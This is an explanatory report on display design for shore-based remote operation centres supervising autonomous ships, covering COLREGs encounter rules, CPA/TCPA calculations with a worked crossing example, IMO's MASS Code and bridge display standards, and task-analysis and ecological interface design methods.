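# Interface design for ship remote operation centres and the display of an autonomous ship's plans

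## The remote operator's job and the basic geometry of a ship encounter

A remote operation centre (ROC) is a place ashore from which people monitor or control ships at sea. These ships sail with a reduced crew or nobody aboard, and many have software that can steer, detect other traffic and plan a manoeuvre without help. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls a ship that can to some degree operate without human action a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The operator supervises such a ship from the ROC and can step in. Nearly everything the operator knows about the ship and the water around it comes through a screen or a loudspeaker, so the design of the displays limits what the operator can notice, understand and correct.

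IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code in effect since 1 July 2026, defines an ROC slightly more broadly, as any location away from the ship from which someone can operate some or all of its functions. This definition would include a centre aboard another vessel, but the centres discussed below are all on land.

### From MUNIN to the fleets of 2026

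The field began with MUNIN, a European Union research project of the early 2010s. Its researchers studied the case of a dry bulk carrier without a crew, which an automatic controller would sail while an operator watched from a "shore control centre", a name that older papers still use for an ROC. The project estimated the operator's workload and tested display designs, according to Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Norwegian companies then applied the idea to short coastal routes, with the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and electric cargo ferries on the Oslofjord. Removing the last people from the ships has been slow. The ferry Marit, built to cross the fjord without a crew, still had two people aboard in July 2026 while awaiting final approval, according to Krogness (2026),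 in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

Most vessels that sail with no one aboard are small. They survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor offshore wind farms, while crewless cargo ships that cross oceans remain a longer-term prospect, according to Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026). Reach Remote 1, for example, is a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. Ocean Infinity, a marine data company, runs several coastal surveillance vessels at once from a control centre in the Middle East, and its shore staff also support large survey ships with small crews, according to its executive Haagensen (2026) in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*. In September 2026 the OMS Group opened a centre in Singapore for long-range craft that survey cable routes, and it employs certified master mariners to pilot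 them, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

These companies want each operator to look after more vessels. *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026) describes a shift at sea from one operator directly controlling each vessel to one operator supervising several. Gilissen and Haagensen both work in the survey business, so their articles are better evidence of what the firms are doing than of how well it works.

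### What the operator does, and what is missing ashore

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides the operator's work into monitoring the ship, assisting it and taking over from it. Monitoring means following the ship's position, machinery and surrounding traffic, and noticing when something starts to deviate from normal. Assisting means supplying what the software lacks while leaving it in control, for example by identifying an object that it cannot classify from the camera images or by answering another ship's radio call. Taking over means setting the course and speed, or steering directly.

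Zhang and colleagues distinguish mainly between remote control, in which the operator handles the vessel in real time, and remote supervision, in which the operator intervenes only when needed. A supervisor can be a backup or a passive operator. A backup operator keeps evaluating the situation and decides whether to step in, so the display must show enough to catch errors the software has not recognised. A passive operator stands by until the system requests help, and then needs above all to understand the situation quickly. This second arrangement depends entirely on the system detecting its own problems. In either case, legal responsibility stays with a human. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* explains that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not aboard.

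An operator ashore loses information that is available aboard the ship. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, drew on site visits, observation and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry operations. Crews aboard rely on engine vibration, machinery noise, the smell of burning insulation and the motion of the hull in a swell. Engineers described catching faults by an odd sound or smell before any alarm threshold tripped. Navigators would also miss judging angles by eye and their informal dealings with nearby vessels. The study did not measure performance, and much of it concerns jobs that do not fully exist yet, but it lists what sensors and screens have to replace. Information also reaches the operator with a delay, and specialists in remote pilotage suggested that more than about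 one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvring. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that operators who watch several reliable ships will seldom intervene, and over time will lose practice and "ship sense", the seafarer's feel for how a hull responds to wind and waves.

### Instruments and situation awareness

Navigators on a conventional bridge judge collision risk by eye and with three main aids, which also feed the screens ashore. Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the range and bearing of whatever reflects them, but it can miss small craft, ice and floating objects until they are close. Ships use AIS, the automatic identification system, to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, so it does not show boats without a transmitter. ECDIS, the approved electronic chart display,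 shows depths, hazards and the planned route. Each aid has gaps, and a remote operator has fewer ways to find them because they cannot look out of a window.

The navigator builds situation awareness from all this. Human-factors researchers divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and foreseeing what comes next (level 3). The definition in IMO's code has the same three parts. A navigator might perceive a ship to starboard, understand that it is on a collision course, and foresee where both ships will be in ten minutes.

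A supervising operator needs all three levels for the software as well as for the traffic: what the software has detected, how it has interpreted the encounter, and what it will do next. Without this, an operator can understand the traffic perfectly and still not know whether the ship is about to turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded from an earlier analysis of the supervisor's tasks that adequate supervision requires insight into how the collision avoidance system processes its information.

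### Who must give way

The COLREGs, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, determine which ship must give way. The first duty in the steering rules is for every vessel to keep a look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (Rule 5, as given in the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*). Under Rule 7, risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and the navigator must assume it exists if there is any doubt. The same rule warns against making assumptions from scanty information, especially from radar.

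When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its own starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead (Rule 15). This give-way vessel must take early and substantial action. Under Rule 8, a ship should change course or speed by enough for the other ship to notice readily, and should avoid a series of small changes.

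The other ship is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. Under Rule 17, however, it may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must do so when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. When a supervised ship holds its course, a remote operator cannot tell from its steady course alone whether it is obeying the rules or its sensors have missed the other ship.

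Several other facts can reverse the answer:

- A power-driven vessel normally keeps clear of a sailing vessel or a vessel engaged in fishing, whichever side it is on.
- A ship coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam is overtaking and must keep clear throughout.
- The division into give-way and stand-on vessels applies only between ships in sight of one another. In fog, when they are not, Rule 19 requires a ship that detects another by radar alone to take avoiding action in ample time if a risk of collision exists.

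So the operator needs to know the other vessel's type, its aspect and the visibility at the scene, as well as its position.

### CPA and TCPA

Most navigation displays summarise an encounter with two numbers. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed (many papers call it DCPA). TCPA is the time until the ships are that close. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) treats CPA as a measure of how severe the encounter is and TCPA as a measure of how urgent it is. *COLREGs-Informed RRT\* for Collision Avoidance of Marine Crafts* (2021) notes that mariners combine CPA with the relative bearing to judge whether a COLREGs situation is developing.

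Both follow from two vectors. Let **r** be the target's position minus own ship's position, and **v** the target's velocity minus own ship's velocity. After a time *t* the separation is |**r** + **v***t*|. Its square is |**r**|² + 2(**r**·**v**)*t* + |**v**|²*t*², a parabola in *t*, and setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

$$\mathrm{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\mathrm{TCPA}|$$

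If the two ships have the same velocity, **v** is zero and the first formula cannot be used. The distance between them never changes, so CPA is the present distance.

A negative TCPA means the closest approach is in the past, so a small CPA does not indicate a future collision (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026, *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*). For example, two ships that left the same pilot station on different courses have a CPA of zero but are in no danger from each other. The formulas also assume that both ships keep a constant velocity, so the figures go out of date as soon as either ship starts to turn.

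### A crossing encounter

Suppose own ship, the one under supervision, steers north at 12 knots (12 nautical miles an hour, about 22 km/h). A target lies 4 nautical miles away on bearing 045° (north-east) and steers west at 12 knots. Both are power-driven and in sight of each other.

With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, **r** = (2.83, 2.83) nautical miles. The target's velocity is (−12, 0) knots and own ship's is (0, 12), so **v** = (−12, −12). Then **r**·**v** = −67.9 and |**v**|² = 288, so TCPA is 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. In that time the relative position changes by (−2.83, −2.83), which cancels **r** exactly. CPA is therefore zero, and the ships are on a collision course. The bearing stays at 045° throughout the approach, which is the warning sign Rule 7 describes. Own ship must give way because the target is on its starboard side.

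If own ship now turns 30° to starboard, and we ignore the time a real hull takes to come round, its velocity becomes (6, 10.4) and **v** becomes (−18, −10.4). TCPA falls to about 11 minutes and CPA rises to 1.04 nautical miles, with own ship passing astern of the target. Because the two speeds are equal in this example, the relative velocity swings through half the angle of the turn, so CPA is the range at the moment of turning multiplied by the sine of half that angle. For a 30° turn at 4 miles, that is 4 × sin 15°.

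| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | Closest approach (minutes from now) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 14.1 | Collision |
| Turn 10° to starboard now | 0.35 | 13.0 | Passes astern |
| Turn 30° to starboard now | 1.04 | 11.2 | Passes astern |
| Turn 30° to starboard after 7 minutes | 0.52 | 12.6 | Passes astern |
| Turn 30° to port now | 1.04 | 19.3 | Crosses ahead |

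The COLREGs require a "safe distance" but give no figure for it, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a display raises a warning. In the last row, a turn to port gives exactly the same CPA as the turn to starboard, but it takes own ship across the target's bow, which Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid if it can. CPA is a distance and does not show on which side the ships pass, so no threshold can separate the two turns, and an operator who sees only "CPA 1.0" cannot tell them apart. For cases where the side matters, Dietrich and colleagues define a signed CPA, which has opposite signs for the two turns.

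Time is the other constraint. Each minute of delay before the 30° turn reduces the passing distance by about 0.07 nautical miles, roughly 135 metres. The operator has fourteen minutes in this example, but on a narrow fjord the same crossing might begin at 1 mile, which leaves three and a half minutes to collision. Even an immediate 30° turn then clears the target by only a quarter of a mile. Part of that time passes while the ship responds to the helm and the operator gets oriented, which is harder after watching a different vessel. Participants in the study by Man and Persson worried about a "carryover effect", in which an operator transfers assumptions from one ship to the next. The operator often has a minute or two left for judgement.

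In that time the operator has to judge whether the ship's sensors have detected everything that matters and whether the planned manoeuvre is sound. This is the central problem in designing the displays, and CPA and TCPA solve only part of it, because a computer can calculate them only for detected objects. If the radar has missed a yacht without AIS on bearing 030°, the starboard turn points own ship straight at the yacht while the screen still shows a comfortable mile of clearance from the target.

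## What the rules and standards require of the displays

No single text specifies a display that would let the operator make that judgement in a minute or two. IMO's MASS Code covers remote operation centres, but it mostly describes what the operator should be able to achieve. IMO's display standards regulate colours, symbols and terms in detail, but they apply to a ship's bridge. The designer has to combine the two with little guidance, because the Code's chapters mention neither the main display standard nor S-Mode, IMO's 2019 guidelines for making navigation equipment look and work alike.

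### The MASS Code

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and to the ROCs that operate them, where the flag state finds existing rules impracticable or insufficient (paragraph 2.1). It does not cover passenger ships. For vessels under 500 gross tonnage, such as the survey craft Reach Remote 1, the resolution only invites governments to apply the Code as far as practicable. The Code's provisions use "should" throughout.

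An ROC needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates (5.3.1). Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may lead to a review of its approval (6.4.2), so a company that wants each operator to watch more ships may have to show again that its displays are adequate.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes parts I and II of the Code as prescriptive and part III as goal-based, which is misleading for a display designer. Paragraph 9.13, in part II, calls for transparency in system design in a single sentence and gives no measure of it. Part III attaches "expected performances" to its goals, and an inspector could check some of them in a few hours. The table covers the provisions that matter most for displays.

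| Provision | What it calls for | Goal or testable |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.4 | Ample time and sufficient information for the operator to gain situation awareness | Goal: no time or content given |
| 9.2 | Human-centred design over the system's whole life | Goal: an assessor can check the process, but the Code sets no result |
| 9.13, 10.4 | Transparent and explainable software | Goal |
| 10.7 | Timely indicators of task status; means to take over and override | Partly testable: "timely" has no figure |
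| 13.3 | One alert per situation where practicable; handling only at the responsible operator's station | Testable |
| 13.4.2 | Alerts organised by ship, with a way to delegate them to another station | Testable |
| 16.5 | An override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides | Mostly testable |
| 17.2.3 | A link adequate for safe operation, taking delay into account | Goal: no limit on delay |
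| 18.2.4 | Operators know the state of the link, what they can control and who has control | Testable with operators |
| 18.2.5 | Only one location has control, and displays ashore and aboard show which | Testable |

Paragraph 8.7.4 matters most to the operator and is among the hardest to test. The operator has 14 minutes before collision in the crossing encounter, or three and a half in the fjord version, and the Code does not specify whether either is "ample". Instead, under paragraph 6.2, the company seeking approval agrees evaluation criteria with the flag state's maritime authority. For the fjord crossing, they might agree that an operator who has just been watching another ship must identify the give-way vessel and the planned turn within 30 seconds. A simulator trial can test that, although another flag state might accept 60 seconds for the same ship.

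The provisions on transparency are weaker than they look, because a good manual and a training course could satisfy much of paragraph 10.4. The paragraph covers all decision-making processes, but the result it describes is that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, with auditable data sources and documentation. The operator's needs during an encounter fall mainly under paragraph 10.7, which calls for accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information and for means to verify the system's behaviour at any time.

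Chapter 16, on navigation, has a larger gap. A voyage plan needs the master's approval before the ship uses it, and software that develops the plan should present it in a form the master can approve (16.4.1). The chapter has no similar provision for avoidance manoeuvres. Under paragraph 16.4.3, the action should be timely, rest on an assessment of the risk and not create another intolerable situation. Under paragraph 16.4.4, the system should alert the master if circumstances make it necessary to leave the voyage plan. In the crossing encounter, a ship could raise such an alert and turn 30° to starboard without ever showing its new course on the operator's screen, and still meet both paragraphs.

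Two other provisions come closer to requiring a display of the ship's plan. The navigation system should make its information and "all analysis accessible as necessary" (16.4.2), and operators should be able to verify decisions the system initiates, "as appropriate" (8.7.1). Together they make a good case for displaying the plan, because an operator cannot verify a turn in advance without seeing it. But the phrases "as necessary" and "as appropriate" leave the decision to the company and the flag state.

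Chapter 13, on alerts, is more specific. It builds on IMO's existing standard for bridge alert management, which ranks alerts by urgency, and is one of the few parts of the Code that deal directly with an operator in charge of several ships. Under paragraph 13.4.4, abnormal situations that concern more than one MASS should count as alarms. This rule may cause trouble. Taken literally, it would classify a slight weakening of a satellite link that serves three ships as an alarm, even if the same fault on one ship deserved only a caution. Paragraph 13.3 calls for as few high-priority alerts as possible, so the designer will have to reconcile the two paragraphs.

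### The display standard and S-Mode

The older rules are easier to test. IMO's *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004), known as MSC.191(79), set common requirements for every navigational display on a bridge. A display that uses colour coding must use red for alarms and must never rely on colour alone (5.5.2 and 5.5.3). Only unacknowledged alarms may flash. The display must indicate the source and validity of its information, with yellow for data of low integrity and red for invalid data (5.6). It must also alert the user immediately if the picture freezes.

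Several rules limit what a user or manufacturer can hide. A user may filter out "sleeping" AIS targets, which are shown with minimal detail, but the display must always show when a filter is on. Nobody may remove an individual AIS target (6.4.3). If the system loses a target, it must mark the last known position and raise an alarm. For a selected radar target, it must give the range, bearing, CPA, TCPA, true course, true speed and the source of the data (6.4.6).

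These rules left makers free to design their own menus and controls, so two compliant radars could put the same function in different places under different icons. S-Mode was meant to solve this problem. *A Critical Analysis of IMO S-Mode Guidelines* notes that variation between makers had led to inconsistency in how navigators see, understand and use essential information. One remedy was to train officers on each type of equipment, but CIRM, the marine electronics makers' association, says in the Nautical Institute's *S-MODE* that this had been unpopular with many shipping companies and users in the case of ECDIS.

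The original proposal was for a complete standard interface alongside the maker's own. CIRM resisted full standardisation. After usability testing, the proposal became what Doherty, in *S-Mode update*, calls "always-on standardization", in which every display has certain standard features all the time and the maker decides the rest. IMO approved the result in 2019 as circular MSC.1/Circ.1609.

The guidelines mainly cover radar, ECDIS and integrated navigation systems, which combine the functions of several instruments. They include standard default settings, so that an officer new to a ship can return a display to a known state before adjusting it. Appendix 2 lists terms and icons for common functions, and appendix 3 defines which information belongs together on the screen. IMO's *Amendments to the Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information* (2019) incorporated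 these two appendices into MSC.191(79), which gives them more weight than they would have in a circular alone. The amendments do not mention the default settings.

The amended standard applies to radar, ECDIS and integrated navigation systems installed from 1 January 2024, and to all other navigational displays on a bridge installed from 1 July 2025. Equipment installed between July 2008 and those dates can still follow the 2004 version, so an operator who joins an ROC from an older ship may never have used S-Mode icons.

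### How far the bridge rules work ashore

The display standards in MSC.191(79) do not formally apply to ROCs, because the resolution covers only displays on the bridge of a ship. Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code lets a flag state treat an ROC as a location directly associated with the navigational bridge, but IMO wrote it to extend the rules on watchkeeping, and it does not make the ROC's screens shipborne displays. According to IMO's records, one delegation disputed even the watchkeeping extension, telling the committee that there was too little experience of ROCs to decide the question.

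The bridge rules are still worth following ashore. Remote operators must hold qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers (14.4.2), so most will have learned on bridge equipment. If yellow meant "low integrity" aboard and "autonomous mode" ashore, an operator under time pressure could easily misread the colour. The rules on colours, missing data, lost targets and hidden filters work equally well aboard and ashore.

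MSC.191(79) is written for a single "own ship", to which every vector, bearing and CPA refers. This causes trouble when one operator supervises more than one ship. Suppose the operator in the crossing encounter also supervises a second ship, 2 nautical miles directly behind the first, on the same course and speed. The target crossing from starboard has a CPA of zero with the first ship in 14 minutes, but a CPA of 1.41 nautical miles with the second in 19 minutes. A label that reads "CPA 1.4" beside the target is dangerous unless it also names the ship it refers to, and neither the standard nor the 2019 amendments require this.

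The standard also does not cover camera video. It requires a radar image combined with a chart to share the chart's reference point, scale, projection and orientation (7.1.2), but it has no corresponding rule for placing a target's symbol over a video picture. It also bars information that is not part of the navigation presentation from permanently occupying any of the main display area (7.1.5), so a designer who wants a fixed video window on the chart would have to argue that the video is part of that presentation.

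The rule about frozen pictures helps only a little with delay. If the link delays data by 30 seconds, the screen can keep refreshing normally while everything on it is out of date. In the fjord version of the encounter, the ships close at about 17 knots, so the target would appear some 260 metres farther away than it really is. TCPA would read 30 seconds too long, with only three and a half minutes left. CPA would still be correct as long as neither ship turned, so it would not reveal the fault. The MASS Code requires operators to know the status of the link (18.2.4). A green "connected" light could satisfy this, but showing the age of the data would be safer.

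The standard also does not require displays to show whether a person or software is steering, though it does require a clear indication of the presentation mode, such as the orientation of the chart (5.8). The MASS Code partly fills this gap by requiring displays to show the present control location, but an operator who sees "ashore" still cannot tell whether a colleague or the software is steering. The standard's nearest equivalent to a planned manoeuvre is the trial manoeuvre, a simulation that navigators run to see what a turn would do. A symbol astern of own ship identifies the simulation (6.4.10). Using that symbol for a turn that the software is about to make would confuse a hypothetical course with a real one.

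### Technical standards and class guidance

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 62288 sets out how a laboratory will judge equipment makers' displays. The current edition, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2021), specifies requirements, test methods and required results in support of MSC.191(79) as amended, and also supports the S-Mode guidelines. It restates IMO's clauses under their original numbers, as the extract of an earlier edition at GlobalSpec shows, so a maker can trace a test back to the rule behind it. The requirement to reveal a frozen picture suits an ROC, where a tester can stop the picture and see whether the display warns the user. IEC amended the standard in November 2024, according to IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2024). It still concerns shipborne displays, so an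 ROC can adopt it by choice or by agreement with the flag state.

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and carry out inspections, often on behalf of flag states. The Norwegian society DNV publishes a guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264. It calls for the designer to define "minimum risk conditions", the states a ship should enter when it cannot continue normally, such as holding position. The MASS Code calls these fallback states, and the ship should notify the operator when it is entering one and while it remains there (8.4.5). The display therefore has to show each of these states.

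ISO 11064 covers the ergonomic design of control centres in any industry, including the room and workstations, which the maritime display rules leave out. Its first part sets out a design process in five phases, from clarifying the centre's purpose to gathering feedback once it is running. Designers analyse the operators' tasks before they plan the layout, so a company that buys consoles before this analysis has not followed the standard.

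### Fixed rules or goals

The dispute over S-Mode will probably return for ROCs. An officer at sea may have to get used to a new bridge every few months, while a remote operator may switch between ships with different equipment several times in one watch. The "carryover effect" that worried participants in the study by Man and Persson supports making those ships look the same on screen. Fixed rules also make it easier for an inspector to fail a display, because the inspector can see whether it marks invalid data in red, while almost any display could be said to provide "sufficient information".

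CIRM objects that a committee designing the whole interface would inevitably harm innovation and ignore users' preferences. This objection has some force, but CIRM represents the companies that would have to redesign their products. IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, similarly concluded in a guideline on displays ashore that it was premature to prescribe specific means of presentation until there was more practical experience. That argument fits ROCs well, because nobody has enough experience operating large crewless ships to know the best way to draw a planned manoeuvre, and a fixed rule written now could lock in a poor method.

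IMO's Code is goal-based and technology-neutral by principle (1.2) and aims to avoid unintended barriers to new technology (1.3). The drawback of this approach is inconsistency, because each company agrees its own criteria with its own flag state. An ROC that operates ships under two flags could have two approved displays in the same room that show the same thing differently. OpenBridge, a shared library of maritime interface components, could reduce this problem, but only among companies that choose to use it.

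S-Mode's history suggests a compromise. The full standard interface failed, but common terms, icons and groupings survived because they left manufacturers free to design the rest. A similar standard for ROCs could specify features about which there is little left to learn, such as alarm colours and how displays mark invalid data, show the age of the picture, name the ship each number refers to and indicate who has control. It could set only a goal for showing or explaining planned manoeuvres until experiments have compared the options.

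### What IMO has still to decide

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of 5 December the session had decided nothing on these questions. Its main task on autonomous ships is to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. IMO reports that the committee's working group was meant to start this planning in May but ran out of time. The draft instructions for December include a reporting template and a data repository. The phase will yield more evidence about displays if the template has fields for what operators misread or overlooked.

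Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction, which bears directly on the operator's screen, to the Code. In May the committee postponed the proposal to the experience-building phase. The IMO plans to develop the mandatory Code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, 2026). Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

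## Working out what the operator needs to see

The MASS Code calls for "sufficient information" but does not specify what that includes, so the designer has to work it out. One established method, goal-directed task analysis, starts from the operator's decisions and derives the information each one requires. Another, work domain analysis, starts from the limits that the ship and the sea impose on anyone, whatever the task. The choice matters more than usual for remote operation because navigators can describe the decisions they make today, but few people have yet worked as remote operators.

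### Starting from the operator's decisions

In a goal-directed task analysis, the analyst states the operator's main goal, divides it into smaller goals and lists the decisions under each. For each decision, the analyst then works out what the operator must perceive, understand and foresee, which are the three levels of situation awareness. In the crossing encounter, one decision is whether to let the software carry on. To make it, the operator must perceive the target's position, course, speed and type, understand that CPA is zero and own ship must give way, and foresee where both ships will be after the planned turn.

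Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, applied the method to collision avoidance under the COLREGs, using interviews with 11 navigators and observations of navigators at work. Van de Merwe and colleagues later drew the resulting information on a mock radar screen, sorted into transparency layers (groups that each disclose one stage of the system's processing). The drawing includes:

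- whether own ship intends to give way, its current and next actions, and its planned track for the next 18 minutes
- the targets the system considers relevant, with the vessel type and kind of encounter for each
- the directions in which own ship has room to manoeuvre, and the factors behind its choice of safe speed
- an identifier and initial classification for every target, and the status of every sensor

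Much of this list concerns the software's view of the traffic, which a navigator on a conventional bridge does not have to check. Sharma used the same method for navigation aboard merchant ships, interviewing seven experienced navigators and consulting three subject-matter experts. Samples this size are enough to collect items, since a single navigator can add one to the list, but too small to rank them reliably. Collision avoidance is only part of the job, and machinery needs its own list, which is the subject of *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*.

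Van de Merwe and colleagues say their analysis does not settle how much of the information to show, or when. They expect that showing it all at once would overload the operator.

A deeper problem is that the list reflects how navigators work now. *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation* (Procee, Borst and colleagues, 2017) reports that Dutch nautical training used to teach navigators to hold course and speed until a risk of collision existed, but now teaches them to make a slight, early change of course that prevents the encounter from developing. Some crossing ferries reportedly give way in every situation. An analyst who interviewed only one of these groups would design a display for that group's habits.

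### Starting from the limits of the ship and the sea

Procee and colleagues describe navigation as an "open" system, in which outside events keep producing situations that no designer foresaw. A list of known decisions will therefore always have gaps. Water depth and rudder force limit the ship whatever strategy the navigator chooses, so a description of these limits should still be useful when something unexpected happens.

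Work domain analysis usually describes the domain as an abstraction hierarchy, a five-level scheme developed by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Each level is a means to the one above it, so the items above any entry show why it is there, and the items below show how the ship achieves it. The table shows an example for an electric cargo ferry that crosses a fjord under supervision from an ROC.

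| Level | On the ferry crossing | What a display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver the cargo to the far quay without harm to people, ships or the fjord | Progress against the timetable |
| Values and priorities | Safe distances before punctuality; compliance with the COLREGs; energy in reserve | The margin left before each limit |
| Functions | Detecting traffic, avoiding collisions, following the route, supervision from ashore | Which functions work, and who or what is in control |
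| Physical processes | Thrust, turning, drift in wind and current, battery discharge, data transmission | Stopping distance, turning path, age of the data |
| Physical objects | Hull, propeller, rudder, battery, radar, cameras, radio link, quays, other vessels | Position and condition of each object |

Suppose a fault limits the rudder to half its normal angle. An ordinary display might show this as a line in an alarm list, at the level of physical objects. The operator also needs to see the consequences at the higher levels of the table. The ferry now turns more slowly, so it must start avoiding other ships earlier and may be unable to keep the safe distance it could easily keep a minute ago. An analyst who asked navigators about normal crossings could easily miss this, because a navigator aboard would feel the ship respond sluggishly and might never mention it.

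Procee and colleagues built a hierarchy of this kind for collision avoidance on a conventional ship. They gave the ship three purposes: progress, horizontal separation and vertical separation. Vertical separation includes clearance under bridges and power cables, which depends on the charted height, the water level and the ship's draught, trim, list and roll. Neither CPA nor TCPA measures this danger. Procee and colleagues cite a 1998 count that found an average of three collisions with bridges a year.

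Their hierarchy would need to be adapted for an ROC because it describes a crewed ship with one rudder and one propeller, and it omits the radio link and collision avoidance system that a supervised ferry needs.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

A hierarchy lists the limits but does not determine how to show them on screen, so designers use another of Rasmussen's ideas, which divides skilled work into three kinds of behaviour. The first, skill-based behaviour, is a practised response to a continuous signal, such as a helmsman holding a course, and takes almost no thought. In the second, rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a known response. For example, a navigator who sees a ship to starboard on a steady bearing turns to starboard and passes astern.

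Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no familiar response fits and the person has to reason about how things work. Procee and colleagues give the example of a navigator who sees a buoy that is not on the chart. The buoy may be a harmless wave-measuring instrument or a marker for a new wreck directly ahead, and the navigator has little time to find out which.

Reasoning of this kind is slow and tiring, so experienced people avoid it when they can. Procee and colleagues explain how they do this with a "decision ladder", a diagram of the steps from noticing an object, through identifying it and weighing the options, to carrying out a manoeuvre. Experienced navigators jump from an early step straight to a late one. This is usually efficient, but Procee and colleagues want a new display to help navigators notice when they have jumped too soon. An operator ashore could easily make this mistake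 by assuming that a ship holding its course is standing on.

Ecological interface design makes the limits on safe action visible on the display. It combines the abstraction hierarchy with the three kinds of behaviour, and it aims to let people work with as little reasoning as the situation allows while still supporting them when they have to reason. *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* (Man, 2019), a doctoral thesis on technology in shipping, sets out the theory. For skill-based behaviour, the operator should be able to see and act on objects directly on the screen, for example by dragging a proposed course. For rule-based behaviour, each mark should consistently correspond to one real limit, so that the operator can trust it as a cue. For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should show the structure of the whole system, so that the operator does not have to keep a model of it in mind.

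*Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities*, by Fay, Roberts and Stanton, gives a simple example for remotely operated underwater vehicles. A typical map shows the vehicle's position and gives its remaining fuel as text. Their version also draws a circle around the vehicle to show how far it can travel on that fuel, so the operator can see at once whether it can reach its destination. The operator could have calculated this, but the circle saves the calculation and puts the answer on the map, where the operator is already looking. A ferry's display could do the same with its battery, although a strong current would distort the circle.

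### Drawing the limits of a crossing

The same approach works for collision avoidance. In the crossing encounter, own ship steers north at 12 knots and the target, 4 nautical miles to the north-east, steers west at 12 knots. Suppose the company sets a minimum CPA of 1 nautical mile and own ship can reach 14 knots. A conventional display shows the present CPA, which is zero. From this the operator can see that something must change, but not which changes would be enough.

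Let **u** be own ship's velocity, **w** the target's velocity, **r** the target's position relative to own ship and *d* the minimum CPA. Seen from the target, own ship moves with velocity **u** − **w**. If this velocity points straight at the target, the ships collide. To pass at distance *d* or more, it has to point away from the target by a large enough angle, so a velocity is forbidden when

$$\angle(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{w},\ \mathbf{r}) < \arcsin\frac{d}{|\mathbf{r}|}$$

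Here the limit is arcsin(1/4), or 14.5°. The relative velocity rotates by half the angle of own ship's turn, so own ship must turn at least 29° to either side.

If it holds its course and changes speed to *s* knots instead, the CPA is exactly 1 mile when

$$\frac{2.83\,|12-s|}{\sqrt{144+s^2}} = 1$$

The solutions are about 7.1 and 20.4 knots. Own ship cannot reach 20 knots, so it must slow to about 7.

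A single round diagram can show all of this. North is at the top, and each point is a velocity that own ship could choose. The direction from the centre is the course, and the distance from the centre is the speed, with the maximum of 14 knots at the rim. A dot straight up from the centre marks the present velocity of 12 knots due north.

The forbidden region is a wedge, which researchers call a velocity obstacle. Its tip is at the target's velocity, 12 knots due west. It widens towards the upper right, with the dot on its centre line. At 12 knots, the wedge blocks every course from 331° through north to 029°. On a northerly course, it blocks every speed above about 7 knots.

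The operator must move the dot out of the wedge, or check that the software's planned manoeuvre will do so. The picture also shows combinations of course and speed changes that would be hard to find from a CPA figure. For example, a 15° turn to starboard is enough if own ship also slows to about 8.7 knots.

So far, the wedge treats port and starboard alike. To show Rule 15's restriction on crossing ahead, the display needs another shaded area, to the upper left of the wedge. At 12 knots, this area covers the courses between due west and 331°, all of which would take own ship across the target's bow. The remaining sensible choices are to turn at least 29° to starboard, slow to about 7 knots, or combine the two.

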